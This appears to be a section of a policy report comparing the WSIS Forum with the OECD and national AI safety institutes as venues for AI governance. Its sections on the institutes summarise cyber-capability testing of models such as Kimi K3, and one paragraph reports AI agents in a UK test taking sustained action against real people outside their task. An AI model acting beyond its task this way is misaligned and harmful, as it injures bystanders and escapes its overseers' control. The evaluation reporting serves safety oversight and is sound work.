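The UN General Assembly's WSIS+20 resolution of December 2025 does not mention the Forum in its four-paragraph section on AI, though governments could have used the resolution to give the Forum a role on AI.

In paragraph 84, governments "note" the Compact's approach to AI governance, a neutral verb that adds nothing to what they had already agreed. In paragraph 85, they encourage partnerships to help developing countries with training, computing power and open AI models. Part of this paragraph, including a promise to build skills in high-performance computing, matches the Global Dialogue's terms almost word for word. In paragraph 87, they note the work to establish the Scientific Panel and welcome the start of the Dialogue. The negotiators were therefore borrowing from the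 Compact and the bodies that followed it when they wrote about AI.

Only paragraph 86 contains a new task. In it, governments asked the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to map existing UN programmes that build AI skills, find the gaps and address them, for example with a fellowship for government officials. The group was to consult the action line facilitators and report to the first Global Dialogue. It has over 50 UN bodies as members, and ITU and UNESCO are its joint secretariat, according to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*. The two agencies also help to run the Forum, so they could just as easily have reported there.

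The working group reported on 7 July 2026. According to the UN's automatic transcript of the session, ITU's deputy secretary-general, Tomas Lamanauskas, cited paragraph 86 and presented an improved version of the UN AI Resource Hub, an online directory, as one of the first practical steps. He said it listed more than 1,000 AI initiatives from 55 UN bodies. A UNESCO official then gave figures of 623 initiatives and 66 bodies, so the two were probably counting different things.

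In her breakdown, only 87 initiatives involved more than one UN body. The directory included 508 AI tools and 498 research products, but only 152 entries for training and reporting on results. These figures point to the gaps that governments had asked about, and suggest that UN agencies find it easier to publish a tool than to teach officials how to use it or find out whether it helped.

The group has therefore done the mapping and begun to identify the gaps, but it has done less on fellowships. ITU's page lists several separate programmes, including a funded one for public-sector professionals and another for women diplomats, rather than a single UN-wide scheme. Officials looking for training can now find the options in one place, a modest improvement that stems from the WSIS+20 resolution. The Forum deserves little credit for it, since it played only a small part in preparing that resolution.

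### The dispute over duplication

CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that during the WSIS+20 negotiations, some governments supported the mapping and the fellowship as ways to build AI skills, while others feared that both would duplicate existing work. This reflected a larger disagreement between governments that wanted to keep AI within the existing WSIS structures and those that backed new bodies.

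A good argument for using existing processes is that every new one requires delegates, travel and preparation. Governments recognised in the resolution that many developing countries struggle to take part in digital policy-making because they lack money and expertise. A ministry with two people working on AI cannot follow every process, and the small number of joint UN initiatives suggests that duplication is a real problem.

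Supporters of new bodies could reply that the old structures had been inadequate. WSIS had no scientific panel and its Forum could not negotiate, so adding those functions would have meant building something new under the WSIS name.

Governments kept both WSIS and the Compact, and called for coherence between them without "wasteful duplication of resources and decision-making processes". Coordinating the two fell largely to UN agencies, through UNGIS's joint plan and the facilitators' road maps. Keeping both was probably the easiest compromise to reach, but it leaves small delegations with more meetings to attend.

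The Forum has competition from outside the UN as well as within it, because some governments do not see UN bodies as the natural place to lead on AI governance. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026) summarises the US statement in Geneva, in which Katy Strickland argued that companies often understand AI development better than governments do and that industry should be a full partner. China wants to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

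David Souter, who led the writing of the UN's twenty-year review of the summit, has concluded that WSIS is no longer the single reference point for digital policy. On AI, the resolution supports his conclusion, since governments looked to the Compact for their approach and to the Dialogue for the report they had requested. WSIS may still matter as a source of experience. One panellist at the Dialogue described it as a twenty-year experiment in working across countries and sectors, and urged the audience to visit the Forum while they were in Geneva. Attending both will be less convenient in 2027, when the Dialogue moves to New York.

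## How does the Forum compare with the OECD and the national AI institutes?

The OECD and the national AI institutes have each influenced AI governance in ways that are easier to trace than the Forum's influence. The EU took most of its legal definition of AI from the OECD, and OpenAI fixed security flaws that a US government institute had found. The Forum's advantage is that almost any country can attend its meetings in Geneva, while the OECD and the institutes work mainly with rich countries. But developing countries that attend get contacts and an audience without any say over rules or tests.

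### From the OECD's definition to the EU AI Act

The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy, which compare policies and agree on standards. It adopted its AI Principles and a definition of an AI system in May 2019. It revised the definition in November 2023, during the last weeks of negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected its new wording to go into the law.

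Most of it did. The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act became law the next year.

| Part of the definition | OECD, November 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | the same |
| Aims | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | the same |
| Operation | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | the same |
| Outputs | predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | the same |
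| Effect | can influence "physical or virtual environments" | the same |
| Autonomy | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness | systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD covers autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ. The EU moved both into its definition of an AI system, so software needs at least some autonomy to fall under the AI Act, though it need not adapt after release. The EU took its phrase about autonomy from the OECD's 2019 definition.

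The wording matters because the Act's duties apply only to systems that fit the definition. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that split the definition into seven elements, to help companies work out whether their software is covered. A phrase from a non-binding OECD text therefore helps determine whether a company has legal duties in 27 countries. Neither the Forum nor UNESCO has an example this clear on the third test, tracing a law back to a body. UNESCO had deliberately avoided a single definition, so it had none for the EU to adopt.

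The OECD earns less credit on the fourth test, whether the change would have happened anyway. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, with its own definition based on a list of software techniques, so the EU would have regulated AI without the OECD. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 contained the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" five months before the OECD adopted it. The Commission takes part in the OECD's work, and people working on the two texts could follow each other's drafts. The OECD probably changed which systems the law covers, but the EU was partly borrowing from a text it had helped to write.

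### The AI Principles and the Hiroshima reports

The OECD AI Principles consist of five values for AI systems, such as transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments. They are not legally binding. When the OECD revised them in May 2024, they had 47 adherents, including the EU and non-members such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. Their reach is somewhat wider, because the G20, which includes China and India, based its own AI principles on them in 2019.

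The OECD also runs a reporting scheme for companies, based on the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 through their Hiroshima AI Process. Its questions follow the code's 11 actions, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* says they cover, among other things, how an organisation identifies risks, protects its information, labels AI-generated content and funds safety research.

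The first round, in 2025, produced 25 reports. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by an AI policy advocacy group, also gives 25 organisations as of 4 May 2026, so the number seems not to have grown in the scheme's first year. Not all are AI developers. EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, a business chamber's copy of an OECD announcement, names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also mentions telecoms companies, advisory firms and educational institutions. Many of the organisations reported using adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

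The OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full under its name, which makes it easier to catch a company contradicting itself. It does not certify the answers, and taking part does not count as compliance with any other set of rules. A company can describe its testing without letting anyone examine the tests, and one with poor practices can choose not to take part. The scheme passes the second test, on reporting, only weakly, but the Forum has no equivalent. In June 2026 the OECD launched a revised version and asked for reports by 1 September, so the OECD's next review should show whether more companies are willing to answer.

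### How the institutes gain influence

A national AI institute usually has no power to stop a company from releasing a model, so its influence depends on access. If a developer lets the institute test a model before release, the staff can report problems while the developer still has time to fix them. Testing after release is too late for that, but the institute can still warn other governments and the companies that might be attacked. Testing at that stage also requires less cooperation from the developer, particularly if it has published the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run the model on their own computers.

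The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends, brought together two years of results. Later, in 2026, UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This gap gives governments a rough idea of how long they have before anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability.

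Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. The US government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

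These agreements have led to at least one specific repair. OpenAI reported that it fixed, within one business day, security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent. Someone else might have found the flaws eventually, but users would have been exposed until then. The repair is a small change compared with a law, but the developer itself credited CAISI, and the Forum lacks this kind of evidence.

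### The Kimi K3 test

In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and reported on it before its weights were available. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

One part of the evaluation tested whether models could turn software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the leading US models produced a full exploit in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, produced none.

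Another part used a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses. The attack required 32 steps across four sections of the network, and the evaluators gave the model initial access. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own if someone directed it to. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and with only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent.

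Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence, so the evaluation was more useful as a warning to defenders than as a check on the developer.

CAISI also has an interest in how such comparisons turn out. Its tasks include assessing "adversary" AI systems, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and helping ensure US dominance of international standards. A finding that Chinese models trail American ones suits that role. The UK's involvement makes the result more credible, but a country close to neither the US nor China might reasonably want an assessment from another source.

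### The institutes' network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government announced the new name, with the UK as coordinator, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* after a meeting in San Diego. Kenya is the only African member and the only one that is not a high-income economy.

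In July 2025 the network published its third joint test, on AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out tasks using tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that the UK, Singapore and Japan led the work, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. At least nine of the ten members took part, including Kenya. They also looked at how agents handle different languages and cultures, which matters to countries whose languages developers tend to neglect.

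A year later the members completed their first guidance on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers how independent evaluators should choose benchmarks, make results comparable and bring out a model's best performance. Because the members agreed on this text, the network passes the first test in a modest way, but the guidance doesn't cover what governments should do about the results.

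### Access that can disappear

In autumn 2026 the UK institute lost early access to some important models, for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of its work. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for British testing, the first time it had bypassed the institute. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the UK until US authorities had tested them.

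Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, gives the official explanation that the US wanted to secure its own systems before the models went to partners. The reason is defensible, but it meant a close ally had to wait. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) presents this as a sign of a softer US stance on international safety work. Developers may now share their models with the UK early, but sharing is still voluntary. Bloomberg has called the UK institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, so a new institute in a smaller country could hardly expect better treatment.

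Testing also carries risks. In August 2026 the UK institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its most dangerous tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A country that cannot afford such precautions probably should not run these tests alone.

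### What can a country without an institute get from the Forum?

The Forum is far more open than either the OECD or the institutes' network.

| Venue | Participation | What participants can do |
|---|---|---|
| WSIS Forum, 2026 | 177 countries, including online participants and the week's two other events | speak and meet people |
| Global Dialogue, 2026 | delegations from 163 countries, by CADE's count | state positions on AI governance |
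| UNESCO's Recommendation | 102 states at the 2021 negotiations | amend the text |
| OECD AI Principles | 47 adherents in 2024, including the EU | commit to a common text |
| Institutes' network | 10 members, including the EU | run joint tests and write guidance |

In general, the more countries a venue includes, the less they can decide there, although UNESCO's negotiations are an exception. The country counts also measure different things, because one person watching online may be enough to put a country in the Forum's total, while a member of the institutes' network has to supply people who can test AI.

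Developing countries can learn what these smaller groups know without the Forum. UK AISI publishes many of its findings and some of its testing software, and France's institute has written advice for evaluators with limited money and staff. The OECD has planned an AI policy toolkit, to be developed with countries outside its own AI partnership. But developing countries lack influence over the choices behind this work, such as which languages the testers include or which systems a definition covers.

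At the Forum it can raise these points in front of companies, regulators and the UN agencies that run training programmes, without joining anything first. Rwanda, which belongs to neither the OECD nor the institutes' network, is documented as having done something like this in its sponsor's slot in 2025. It is not known whether any other government or company acted differently afterwards, and poor countries do not all have equal access to a slot that comes with sponsorship.

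Attending the Forum gives governments little influence over AI governance. A software company in Kigali that sells to Europe has to follow the EU's definition regardless of what its government said in Geneva. Governments may need to be present before anyone can take their concerns into account, but this is a better argument for attending meetings where decisions are made. The Global Dialogue also weakens the Forum's claim to be distinctive, since it is nearly as open and deals only with AI.

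The Forum is more useful when a country's difficulties with AI are difficulties with digital development. A government whose schools lack reliable internet may gain more from meeting telecoms regulators and development lenders than from a statement on advanced models. Esterhuysen valued those contacts in 2025.

Kenya has found more direct routes to influence than the Forum. It helps design joint tests through the institutes' network, and its UN ambassador influenced the WSIS+20 resolution by co-leading the negotiations in New York.
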